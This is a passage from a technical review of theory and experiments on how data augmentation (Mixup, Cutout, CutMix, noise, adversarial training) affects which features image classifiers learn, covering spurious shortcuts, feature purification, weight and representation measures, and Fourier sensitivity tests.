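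Others have since proved results about spurious features in similar networks, though without augmentation. In the dataset that Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse, every example contains a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious one of strength β_s. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. They prove that if the spurious feature is much stronger, the network learns it quickly and barely learns the core feature in the same period. Its accuracy is then α overall, but zero on the examples where the two features disagree. The growth rates in the proof suggest a more general condition under which the network learns the shortcut first:

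β_c³ < β_s³·(2α − 1).

Augmentation could change two quantities on the right-hand side. It lowers α when it weakens the correlation, and it lowers β_s when it makes the cue fainter, as blurring does to the texture of grass. With β_s = 1, β_c = 0.6 and α = 0.95 (the value for the bird pictures in Waterbirds), the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.90, so the network learns the background first. If blurring halves β_s without affecting the core feature, the core feature becomes stronger than the cue (0.6 against 0.5), and the network learns it first even though the correlation is unchanged. If augmentation instead lowers α to 0.6, the right side drops to 0.20 and the condition no longer holds, but the analysis doesn't determine which feature the network then learns first. At α = 0.5, the gradient toward the cue is zero from the start of training.

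Decorrelation and blurring can thus have the same effect on the order in which a network learns features, which is one reason the competing explanations of augmentation are hard to tell apart from test accuracy alone. The cubes in the formula come from the network that Deng and colleagues chose, so the exact trade-off between decorrelation and blurring wouldn't carry over to other networks.

Experiments by Deng and colleagues support the idea that the order in which a network learns features matters. On synthetic data with α = 0.98, ordinary training reached 97.7% accuracy overall and 0% on the worst group. When they made the core feature stronger than the spurious one and kept the same imbalance, the network learned the core feature. They also trained networks on a small balanced subset first and then added the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy on the synthetic data rose to 93.0% when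 they added the data gradually, but only to 74.2% when they added it all at once. On Waterbirds, the gradual method raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 90.3%. A network that learns the core feature first can therefore keep using it after the imbalance returns, but this isn't guaranteed. Unlike generic augmentation, the method also requires labels for the spurious feature.

A shortcut slows the learning of the core feature even when it doesn't prevent it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives by how much for a two-layer network and features that are parities (whether an odd number of certain inputs are on). Once the network has learned a cue that agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, the gradient toward the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its original size.

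The formula follows from the errors that remain after the network learns the cue. With λ = 0.95, the network assigns 95% probability to the class that the cue indicates. It is off by 0.05 on 95% of the examples and by 0.95 on the rest, for an average error of 0.095. Before training, it was off by 0.5 on every example. The ratio of the two averages is 0.19, so the core feature gets about a fifth of its original gradient. An augmentation that reduces the agreement to 70% would raise this ratio to 0.84, which is close to no slowdown. The slowdown also starts sooner if the cue is simple, because the network learns it earlier.

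At λ = 1 the factor is zero, which fits the main theorem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). In that model, the core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and the spurious feature is linear and therefore simpler. The spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. So there are now proofs that gradient descent can favour a spurious feature in a nonlinear network. Shen and colleagues did not prove that a realistic augmentation reverses the order, and that claim still rests on their sketch and on inferences like the ones above.

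### Rare true features: Mixup, Cutout and CutMix

Like the theorems of Shen and colleagues, most later theory about specific augmentations concerns rare true features, but it drops their assumption that the augmentation converts common features into rare ones. That assumption can hold for the direction a cow faces, which mirroring reverses, but no flip or rotation turns a brown cow black. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, therefore ask whether blending images with Mixup can help with rare features that an augmentation can't produce from common ones.

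In their model, each example contains either a common feature, v, or a rare one, v′, which has frequency ρ. They prove that ordinary training memorises the rare examples and has a test error of at least about ρ/2. With Mixup, the error is close to zero at some point during training. Some blended examples contain a patch of the form λv + (1 − λ)v′. Filters learn the common feature quickly, and a filter already growing toward v responds to this patch, so the resulting update also moves it toward v′.

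The theorem sets ρ at about n^(−3/4). If we ignore constants, a dataset of 10,000 examples would contain about ten rare ones, and the guaranteed error of ordinary training would be only 0.05%. The proof shows a difference in what the network learns, but it can't explain gains of several percentage points.

Zou and colleagues also find that the benefit arises early in training. When they switched Mixup off partway through, test errors were similar to or lower than those with Mixup used throughout. On CIFAR-10, Mixup still helped when they blended the labels in a different proportion from the images. This result counts against the original explanation that Mixup teaches the network to behave linearly between examples.

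Oh and Yun study Cutout and a variant, CutMix, which fills the blanked-out area with a piece of another image and mixes the labels to match. Their dataset has features at three levels of rarity and two strengths of noise. At the start of training, the network picks these up in the following order:

common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise, extremely rare features.

In ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then memorises the remaining examples through their strong noise. Cutout sometimes removes the patch with the strong noise and leaves the feature in place. If it blanks two of eight patches at random, it does this in about 21% of the copies. The remaining noise in those copies is weak, and the network learns rare features faster than it memorises weak noise. It still doesn't learn extremely rare features, because there are too many patches with weak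 noise for Cutout to blank them all.

With CutMix, by contrast, Oh and Yun prove that every patch of a training example contributes equally to the output when the loss is at its minimum, however rare the patch's feature or strong its noise. To reach that minimum, the network has to use all the features. The table shows the test error their formulas give for the frequencies in their simulation.

| Training method | Common (80%) | Rare (15%) | Extremely rare (5%) | Implied test error |
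|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | learned | missed | missed | 10% |
| Cutout | learned | learned | missed | 2.5% |
| CutMix | learned | learned | learned | near 0 |

In the simulation with 300 examples of three patches each, the networks learned and missed the same features as in the table. The simulation's parameters did not meet the exact conditions of the theorems, so the result suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on those conditions.

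Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, bring these methods into one framework. Each class has two true features, such as the nose and the tail of an aircraft. Most pictures show both, but a few show only one. Ordinary training learns just one feature per class, and chance differences in the initial weights determine which. The network then gets about half of the single-feature test pictures wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish two effects of augmentation:

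- *Partial feature removal* hides one of the features in some copies, as random crops, colour changes and Cutout can. The network has to learn both features, and it classifies nearly all single-feature pictures correctly.
- *Feature mixing* weakens the original features and adds features of other classes, as Mixup does. The network learns its features more strongly and withstands more noise, but accuracy on clean pictures doesn't change.

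CutMix combines both effects, and the ranking in Li and colleagues' experiments roughly matches the theory's prediction. On the ordinary test set of CIFAR-100, a small-image dataset with 100 classes, a VGG-16 network reached 63.7% accuracy without augmentation, 66.9% with Cutout, 67.4% with Mixup, 69.3% with random crops and 71.5% with CutMix. Colour changes added only half a point. Li and colleagues did not measure which features the networks had learned, so other explanations of augmentation could account for the same results.

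The finding that Mixup doesn't help on clean pictures seems to conflict with the theorem of Zou and colleagues, but the two results assume different data. In the framework of Li and colleagues, most pictures contain both features of their class, and Mixup weakens both equally, so it does little to make a network that relies on one feature learn the other. In the model of Zou and colleagues, a picture with the rare feature lacks the common one, so the network must learn the rare feature to classify it correctly. Which theorem applies to a real dataset depends on how its features occur together, and nobody knows this for photographs.

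*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the network learns one feature fast and another slowly, to study images from diffusion models. Both features indicate the true label. For comparison, it considers sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss. This method speeds up learning of the slow feature, so the network learns the two at more similar rates.

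None of these proofs shows that augmentation steers a network away from a shortcut, and some of them suggest the opposite. Suppose one of the two features in the framework of Li and colleagues is the sky behind the aircraft. If the sky accompanies the label as reliably as the tail does, the proof still applies. Partial removal then pushes the network to learn both features. This helps a network that would otherwise have used only the sky, but a network that would have used only the aircraft now relies on the sky as well. Similarly, if every patch contributes equally under CutMix, a patch of grass should count as much as a patch of cow. Neither Li and colleagues nor Oh and Yun analyse spurious features, so these are extrapolations from the same mechanisms that produce the benefits.

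### When Mixup favours the shortcut

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, show that Mixup can favour spurious features. They consider one feature that varies little within each class, such as a fixed background, and another that varies a lot but separates the classes better, such as the object. They prove that a linear model trained with Mixup relies almost entirely on the low-variance feature, and that the weight on the other approaches zero as the low-variance feature's variance within each class does. The same is true of label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged but softens the labels, for instance from 100% to 95% certainty. By contrast, ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) puts at least half of the squared weight on the feature that separates the classes better.

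The cause is the softened labels. With ordinary labels, a more confident correct answer always lowers the loss, so a feature that separates the classes widely is useful even if its strength varies. With softened labels, the best output is a specific number, and the loss rises when the output is above or below it. A cue that looks identical in every picture of a class lets the model produce that number every time. For nonlinear networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that variation in the output raises the loss, not which features the network learns.

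They tested the prediction on pictures of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. In the training images, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class, and they left the test images unchanged. They then trained linear classifiers with Mixup, label smoothing or weight decay, using 20 strengths of each. Mixup and label smoothing gave high test errors at every strength that softened the labels, and the trained weights were concentrated on the altered pixel. Weight decay gave much lower errors at every strength above zero.

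In a second test, Chidambaram and Ge gave each class of handwritten digits a faint background colour, then reassigned the colours among the classes in the test images. A small nonlinear network showed the same pattern. But they chose faint colours because weight decay succeeds only if the digit separates the classes better than the background does. The tests therefore show that Mixup can fail where weight decay works, but not that weight decay protects against shortcuts in general.

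Chidambaram and Ge point out that their result is compatible with Zou and colleagues' analysis, in which common and rare features are both constant within a class while the noise varies. In both analyses, Mixup favours features that stay the same from one example to the next. This helps when the constant feature is a black cow's shape, but it does harm when the feature is a spurious cue such as the pasture.

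## Purified weights: theory and inspection of trained networks

Feature purification concerns how cleanly a network learns features, rather than which features it learns, the subject of the results so far. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right that adversarial training removes dense mixtures, we should be able to check a trained network's weights for the change. Several groups have done this, but their findings are harder to interpret than they first appear.

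### The sparse-coding picture

The theory describes an input as

x = M·z + ξ.

The columns of M, written M₁ to M_d, are the features, which are perpendicular vectors of length one. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is present. It is sparse, meaning only about k of its d entries are nonzero in any one input. In a photograph, for example, the features might be an ear, a wheel or a patch of grass, and each picture contains only a few of the possible features. The vector ξ is dense noise, spread over all directions.

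In the task that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, every feature contributes to the label with a weight of similar size. In the simplest case, the label is the sign of the sum of all entries of z. The noise can have a larger norm than the signal, so a linear classifier may fail even on ordinary inputs. A neuron with a threshold does better because the threshold filters out weak matches, including those produced by most of the noise. An ideal network would have one such neuron for each feature, with weights pointing along that feature alone.

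Ordinary training comes close to this ideal. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many neurons end up with weights of roughly the form

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·(sum of all the other features).

The last part is the dense mixture. Suppose there are a million possible features, of which 400 are active in each input with a strength of +0.05 or −0.05. The signal has length 1, and the feature values typically add up to about +1 or −1. Each trace in the mixture is only 0.0004 in size, but a million of them together have a length of 0.4.

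On an ordinary input, the mixture changes a neuron's response by about 0.0004, which is under 1% of the 0.05 that an active feature produces. It therefore has little effect on accuracy. But an attacker can add a tiny amount of every feature at once. A perturbation of this kind with length 0.01, or 1% of the signal's length, shifts each neuron's response by 0.004. The shift goes in the same direction for all 400 active neurons, so the network's output changes by about 1.6, which is enough to flip a typical prediction. Against a network without the mixture, the most damaging perturbation of the same length would change the output by only 0.2. (The example ignores constants and gives each feature one neuron.)

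The mixture comes from gradient descent. At each step, the weights move toward whatever correlates with the label on average. The sum of all features correlates with the label, so a little of it accumulates in every neuron. This barely affects results on ordinary examples, so further training doesn't undo it. More data doesn't help, since the proof holds even with unlimited examples. The harmful direction depends on the task and not on the random starting weights, which could explain why a perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained independently.

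### What adversarial training changes

The main theorem compares a two-layer network before and after adversarial training. After ordinary training, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a small perturbation makes it misclassify nearly all of them. After further adversarial training, it classifies nearly all inputs correctly even under the worst perturbation of a similar size. The squared weight changes from adversarial training add up to a vanishing fraction of the sum of the squared weights.

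Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly trims a small part of each feature, and that it neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. They also prove that simpler models, such as low-degree polynomials, can't become robust in this setting when the attacker can change every input value by a small amount. Such models can't set faint signals to zero, so the signals add up.

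The proof requires adversarial training to start from a network already trained in the ordinary way. This choice is partly for convenience. Two networks can compute nearly the same thing with very different weights, so comparing the weights of independently trained networks would reveal little. The same problem affects most of the measurements discussed below.

The biggest limitation for the question of shortcuts is that the model contains no spurious features. Because every feature helps determine the label, the theorem gives no reason to think purification would make a network rely less on a cue such as grass.

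### How far the weights moved

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with two deeper networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34. They compared weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them (ignoring its sign), which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. According to the theory, most neurons should show the following pattern:

| Weight vectors compared | Expected similarity |
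|---|---|
| A neuron at its random start and after either kind of training | at most about 0.2 |
| The same neuron after ordinary and after adversarial training | at least about 0.8 |
| Two different neurons in the same network | at most about 0.2 |

They report that both networks fit this pattern. In the numerical example above, removing the mixture gives a similarity of 0.93. A similarity of 0.8 allows the part that changed direction to be three quarters as long as the part that stayed, which is a looser standard than "a small part of each feature" suggests.

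For ResNet-34, they examined one layer at a time:

1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the data).
2. Freeze all layers below the chosen one, and reset the chosen layer and those above it to random weights.
3. Train the reset layers on ordinary images for 50 epochs.
4. Train the same layers adversarially until accuracy matches that of step 1.

After step 3, accuracy was above 80% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. After step 4, it was above 65% on ordinary images and 42% under attack. So even when the lower layers came from a robust network, ordinary training of the upper layers removed all the robustness.

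Step 4 usually took fewer than 50 epochs. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped it early because neurons might otherwise drift or even swap places, which would make the comparison meaningless. Stopping early is reasonable, but it also favours the theory. The experiment shows that a limited change in the weights is enough for robustness, not that adversarial training always limits itself to such a change.

They also checked whether the part removed was dense. They could reconstruct images from about 4% or fewer of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, while features from ordinary training required more. Perturbations that fooled an ordinary network were also denser than those that fooled a robust one. These results are consistent with purification but don't exclude other explanations. For example, adversarially trained models also rely more on low frequencies, and a filter might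 look purer simply because it loses fine detail.

The theory is still in use. For example, *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) adopts its description of the weights to relate the two kinds of training.

All the networks in these experiments were trained with ordinary augmentation, in the form of random crops and flips. The ResNet-34 trained on otherwise unaltered images still had an accuracy of 93.9% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. If vulnerability to small perturbations is a sign of dense mixtures, crops and flips did not prevent those mixtures from forming.

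### RandomMask and feature decoupling

Wen and Li analyse random augmentation in contrastive learning, where the network has to match two altered copies of an image. They use the same sparse-coding model, but the unwanted part is now the noise ξ in the input, which differs from image to image and has a much larger norm than the signal.

Without augmentation, the two copies of an image are identical, and the easiest way to match them is by their noise, which is strong and unique to each image. Wen and Li prove that the network's representation of an image is then almost the same as its representation of the noise alone. A linear classifier that uses these representations can't predict the labels, however many labelled examples it gets.

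The RandomMask augmentation makes two copies of an image and assigns each pixel to one of them at random, with equal probability. It doubles the pixel's value in that copy and sets it to zero in the other, so the two copies have no pixels in common.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and contains a feature of length 1 spread evenly over all of them, so that each pixel carries 0.01 of it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so its total length is about 100 × 0.1 = 10. A neuron aligned with the feature responds to the whole image with 1, give or take 0.1 from the noise. Each masked copy contains half of the feature at double strength, so the neuron again responds with about 1, give or take 0.14, and detects the feature in both copies.

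Between identical copies, the noise contributes about 10² = 100 to the match, compared with 1 for the feature. After masking, each copy contains noise from different pixels, and these values are independent, so a neuron that responds to noise in one copy is no more likely to respond in the other. On average, the noise then contributes nothing to the match, and only the feature remains useful. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling.

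Training with RandomMask provably gives each neuron at most a few features, and each feature has at least one neuron devoted to it. The noise then hardly affects the representation, and a linear classifier built on it is nearly perfect.

The argument requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and features that extend across the image. Wen and Li present RandomMask as an analogue of random cropping, but real crops consist of neighbouring pixels and often overlap. Two crops of the same photograph also share many irrelevant properties, such as a yellowish tint, which the network can use to match them.

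This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which training with crops alone left a mixture of colour features that kept the classes from separating clearly. With colour distortion added, edges and shapes also became clearer, and neurons in AlexNet responded to fewer images. Without augmentation, the weights still moved away from their random starting values, but the features looked meaningless and the representations were dense.

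Colour distortion here meant randomly changing colours and randomly converting images to grey. The evidence is mainly pictures of learned features, two-dimensional maps of the representations and histograms of neuron activity. It shows that the type of augmentation matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the mixture disappeared.

These results have limited bearing on shortcuts for two reasons. The noise in the theory is unrelated to any label, whereas a shortcut such as pasture occurs in many images and predicts their class. Pasture would also be visible in both masked copies. Under the theory's definitions, it would count as a sparse feature, so the network should learn it and feature decoupling would then preserve it.

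Wen and Li found that networks trained with labels had sparse activity regardless of augmentation, so by this measure augmentation had no dense activity to remove. These networks also kept many more colour features than the contrastive ones, but they were trained without colour distortion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels or the augmentation made the difference. Colour can also be a useful cue, for example in identifying a ripe tomato.

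### Adversarial and random augmentation in pre-training

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of purification. They studied which networks have the lowest loss, without following the steps of gradient descent. Under the sparse-coding assumptions, many networks minimise the ordinary loss, including some whose neurons mix several features. Only those in which almost every neuron has a single feature minimise the adversarial loss.

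In contrastive learning, RandomMask purifies weights by removing noise shared by two copies of the same image, while adversarial training purifies them mainly through pairs of different images. In a simulation by Xing and colleagues, the adversarial loss on different images rose from 0.83 to 0.99 as the number of features per neuron increased from one to ten, while the loss on copies of the same image stayed the same. Only the adversarial loss on different images therefore penalises neurons that combine several features.

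They then pre-trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by contrastive learning, replaced the last layer and trained the new layer on ordinary labelled images. The random augmentation was cropping and colour distortion, as in Wen and Li's experiments. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Pre-training | Crops and colour distortion | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
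|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | no | 88.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary contrastive | yes | 89.7% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial contrastive | no | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial contrastive | yes | 83.1% | 39.3% |

Adversarial training made a large difference to robustness, while random augmentation made almost none. This is probably the best evidence against the broad claim that augmentation purifies weights. Crops and colour changes may remove some unwanted features from a contrastive network, but they don't remove whatever makes it vulnerable to small perturbations.

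The 88.9% in the top row is surprising, because Wen and Li's theory predicts that a network trained without suitable augmentation learns useless features. One possible reason is that training still used flips as augmentation. Another is that real images lack the overwhelming independent noise that the theory assumes.

Xing and colleagues also show that robustness can survive ordinary training if most of the network stays fixed. When they adversarially trained a network with labels and then trained a new last layer on ordinary images, accuracy under attack was still 42.9%. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, by contrast, ordinary training changed several upper layers and robustness fell to zero.

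### Measuring weights under class imbalance

Dablain and Chawla measured weights directly, but they studied augmentation that balances classes by adding examples to the rare ones. They used three image datasets and five tabular ones in which some classes had far fewer examples than others. The simplest method, random over-sampling, only copies existing examples. Others, such as SMOTE and ADASYN, create new ones by interpolating between examples of the same class. REMIX blends examples as Mixup does, and EOS interpolates between a network's internal representations instead of its inputs.

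Weight change here is the absolute difference between each weight in the ordinary model and its counterpart in the augmented one, divided by the size of the original weight and then averaged. For neural networks, the average covers only the final classification layer. The average change ranged from 150% to 976% for logistic regression, from 214% to 509% for neural networks on tabular data, and from 213% to 2,077% for image networks.

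They also compared the features each model relied on most, which they called the top-K features. For logistic regression, they multiplied each feature by its weight, averaged the products within each class, and selected the ten largest. For neural networks, they calculated how strongly the prediction would respond to a small change in each input, then kept the top ten features on tabular data and the top 10% of pixels in each test image. The overlap between ordinary and augmented models averaged about 60% for logistic regression and 45% for neural networks on tabular data. For image networks, it was about 25% with over-sampling or REMIX, compared with the 10% expected if the pixels were selected at random.

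Dablain and Chawla describe the changes in accuracy as "relatively modest" compared with these large internal changes, which is only partly right. On the tabular datasets, over-sampling raised average balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, from 61.5% to 75.4%. Macro F1, which also takes false alarms into account, rose by only about three points. Interpolation added nothing on average, with 74.7% balanced accuracy, so most of the benefit on tabular data came from balancing the classes and not from creating new examples.

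The results on images were more mixed:

| Dataset | Method | Mean weight change | Overlap of top pixels | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | – | – | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | over-sampling | 307% | 26% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | EOS | 268% | 75% | 79.0% |
| iNaturalist | none | – | – | 59.4% |
| iNaturalist | over-sampling | 2,077% | 27% | 65.3% |
| iNaturalist | REMIX | 1,638% | 27% | 57.9% |
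| iNaturalist | EOS | 540% | 82% | 64.3% |

The size of the internal change did not match the size of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, EOS gave a larger gain than over-sampling, even though it changed the weights and the important pixels less. EOS's overlap with the ordinary model is high partly because the two share their earlier layers. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, REMIX changed the weights by more than 1,600%, but accuracy fell.

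### Why a changed weight doesn't show a removed shortcut

The percentages partly reflect how Dablain and Chawla calculated them. If one weight rises from 1 to 1.05 and another from 0.01 to 0.06, the increases are 5% and 500%, which average about 250%. Weights near zero can dominate the result even though they hardly affect any prediction.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance. Two neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights will usually end up with different final weights, and Dablain and Chawla don't report how large that difference is. The objection is weaker for logistic regression, which has a single best solution under the weight penalty they used, so any change in its weights should come from the data.

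Even a real change in the weights need not involve a shortcut. Over-sampling copies pictures without altering anything in them, yet it produced the largest change in the table. It can also encourage a model to rely on a shortcut by making the shortcut more useful. Suppose a dataset has 100 cows and 1,000 camels, and 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass. Of the 190 pictures with grass, 90 show cows, so predicting "cow" for every picture with grass is right 47% of the time. After the cow pictures are copied until there are 1,000, the same prediction is right 90% of the time.

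*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives a general reason for caution. In a two-layer network with standard ReLU neurons, multiplying all first-layer weights by ten and dividing all second-layer weights by ten leaves every prediction the same. By the measure that Dablain and Chawla used, the first-layer weights would change by 900% and the second-layer weights by 90%, even though the network would still have the same shortcuts.

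Conversely, a network might stop relying on grass because a few important weights changed while millions of others stayed the same, so the average change would be close to zero. A large average change is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a shortcut is gone. Establishing that requires changing the suspected cue and seeing whether the predictions change.

The top-K measurements are somewhat closer to this, since they depend on how the model responds to its inputs. But a shift in the important pixels could mean that a model switched from relying on the grass to relying on the cow, from the cow to the grass, or from one part of the cow to another. Dablain and Chawla did not mark which pixels were core and which were spurious, so their overlap figures don't show which of these happened.

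### Weight spectra

Another approach summarises a whole layer by its spectrum. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the spectrum lists the amount of stretching in each direction. Some measures of the spectrum describe its overall scale, while others describe its shape, such as whether a few directions dominate.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, used such measures to compare augmentation with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They fine-tuned CLIP on four image datasets with ten augmentation settings, including added noise and several automatic policies. They also trained a smaller image network from scratch and fine-tuned a language model on tweets.

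Weight decay reduced the scale of the weights in every layer of the main CLIP model, while dropout and augmentation increased it in the early layers and reduced it in the later ones. The three methods showed no statistically significant differences in the measures of shape. Ba and colleagues conclude that augmentation acts as a regulariser and resembles dropout more than weight decay.

Even if augmentation is a regulariser, it may not steer a model away from shortcuts, because a general pressure toward smaller weights applies to both core and spurious features.

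The measures themselves are also open to question. Mason-Williams and colleagues prove that measures of scale can be made arbitrarily large or small without changing what the network computes, as in the rescaling example. Rescaling does not affect the main measure of shape, an exponent called alpha, so they tested it separately on 100 networks they trained on handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, within the range of 2 to 6 that earlier work associated with good training.

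They then replaced individual layers with their starting weights or with new random ones. Accuracy sometimes stayed high while alpha moved far outside the supposedly good range, and sometimes collapsed while alpha stayed around 5. They found similar problems in larger image and language models. If alpha can't reliably distinguish a working layer from a broken one, it is unlikely to show which cues a network uses.

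The comparison by Ba and colleagues still has some value. The networks they compared had the same architecture and similar training, and nothing suggests that training rescaled some of them arbitrarily. The patterns may well be real effects of augmentation, but they don't show which features account for them.

### Comparing representations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing how networks represent the same images. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained image classifiers with different types and strengths of augmentation. They recorded each network's hidden-layer activity on 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

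Each of the 10,000 images becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a network's representation is a cloud of points. Before measuring the distance between two clouds, He and colleagues centred them, scaled them to the same size and rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. The rotation matters because two networks can distribute the same information differently among their neurons.

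After this alignment, the networks formed orderly paths as the augmentation became stronger. A linear model could use a network's representation of unaltered images to predict quite accurately how much noise had been in that network's training data. Without the rotation, the order disappeared, even though the networks had started from the same random weights. A neuron-by-neuron comparison can therefore miss a systematic effect of augmentation.

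The study also measures how much representations vary by chance between random seeds, a baseline the weight measurements lack. When He and colleagues varied the size and strength of noisy patches in the training images, weak augmentation changed the representation about as much as a new seed did, and only stronger augmentation had a clearly larger effect. With weak augmentation, a difference between two individual networks may therefore come from the seed alone. The distances between representations also don't show whether a network moved toward core features or away from them.

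## Fourier tests: which frequencies augmented models rely on

Fourier tests are more direct than comparisons of weights or representations because they measure how predictions change when the frequencies in an image are altered. Yin and colleagues used them to explain why training on noisy images makes a classifier better at recognising noisy images but worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast ones. They attribute this to noise pushing the model toward low frequencies.

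### The filtering test

Yin and colleagues first tested how much the low and high frequencies in an image each reveal about its label. They trained and tested models on severely filtered images from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

After low-pass filtering, the photographs looked like simple blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. People could barely see anything in the high-pass filtered images, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to display what was left. Accuracy on the high-pass filtered images still reached 50%.

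Both ends of the spectrum therefore predict the label. Because each model trained on filtered images, the test shows what a model can use, but a model trained on unfiltered images might still not use the residue. The test also does not show that the residue is spurious, because the residue predicted the labels of new images from the same source, and the experiment included no images in which it failed to do so.

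### How a Fourier heat map works

To find out which frequencies affect an ordinary model, Yin and colleagues added single waves to its test images. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. Choose one frequency and direction, and create the matching wave U, a pattern of regular light and dark stripes.
2. Scale the wave to a fixed strength v. They set its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) to 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.
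3. Add the wave to a test image X or subtract it, choosing at random for each colour channel. The altered image is X + r·v·U, where r is +1 or −1.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 test images and record the model's error rate.
5. Colour one cell of a chart according to that error rate, then move on to the next wave. The lowest frequencies go in the centre of the chart and the highest at the edges.

The study compared an ordinary model with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. The ordinary model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but slightly more at the lowest ones. A test with random noise confined to a narrow band gave similar results. The ordinary model's error rate was less than half that of the other two in the lowest band, but much higher than theirs in high bands. All three models had trained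 with flips and crops, so these common augmentations had not removed the ordinary model's sensitivity to high frequencies.

In a linear model, a wave of fixed strength shifts the output in proportion to the weight at that frequency, so the heat map is roughly a map of the weights. But it is limited as evidence about shortcuts. Every wave has the same strength, although natural images contain much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so a high error rate at high frequencies may come from a disturbance far larger than any the model normally encounters. The added wave also has no connection to the label, so the heat map shows which frequencies easily disturb a model, but not whether the cues it uses at those frequencies are core or spurious.

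### Why noise favours low frequencies

A linear model also shows why training on noise should have this effect. Suppose the strength of one frequency in an image is X, with variance S, and the label depends on it with a coefficient β. If the different frequencies are uncorrelated, least squares sets each weight to the covariance of X and the label divided by the variance of X, which is βS/S = β. Adding random noise of variance N to X leaves the covariance unchanged but raises the variance to S + N. The weight becomes

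β · S/(S + N).

Gaussian noise has the same variance N at every frequency, so it shrinks the weights most at high frequencies, where the signal's variance S is small. With N = 25, a low-frequency component with S = 2,500 keeps 99% of its weight, and a high-frequency component with S = 6.25 keeps 20%.

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik et al., 2022) derives a more general formula for linear models. If an augmentation leaves each image unchanged on average, training on randomly augmented copies is equivalent to adding a penalty that depends on how the copies vary. For Gaussian noise, this is ridge regression, which penalises all weights equally. Noise concentrated in certain frequencies penalises the weights at those frequencies.

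The shrinkage formula explains why noise training reduces sensitivity at high frequencies, but not why it increases sensitivity at the lowest ones, since every weight in the formula shrinks. The increase may occur because different frequencies carry overlapping information. Suppose the two components above both reflect the label, each with an independent error as large as the signal. Without noise, the best linear model relies on both equally. With N = 25, it shifts toward the low-frequency component, whose weight rises by about 41%, while the weight on the high-frequency one falls by 84%.

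This shift can increase reliance on shortcuts, because the formula depends on how strongly a component varies, not on whether it is core or spurious. If the low-frequency component is the green of a pasture and the high-frequency one is the outline of a horn, noise training makes the model rely more on the pasture.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding noise to a network's hidden layers penalises high-frequency functions. Here "frequency" refers to how rapidly the network's output fluctuates as its input changes, which is different from how much the network relies on fine detail. For example, a linear model that detects a checkerboard pattern relies entirely on high spatial frequencies, but its output changes smoothly as the pattern becomes stronger.

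### The trade-off between corruptions

Yin and colleagues tested the consequences on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Shot noise, one of these, is the grain in pictures taken in poor light. For comparison, they trained a model whose inputs passed through a fixed low-pass filter, and another with AutoAugment, minus its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them. The table shows accuracy.

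| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

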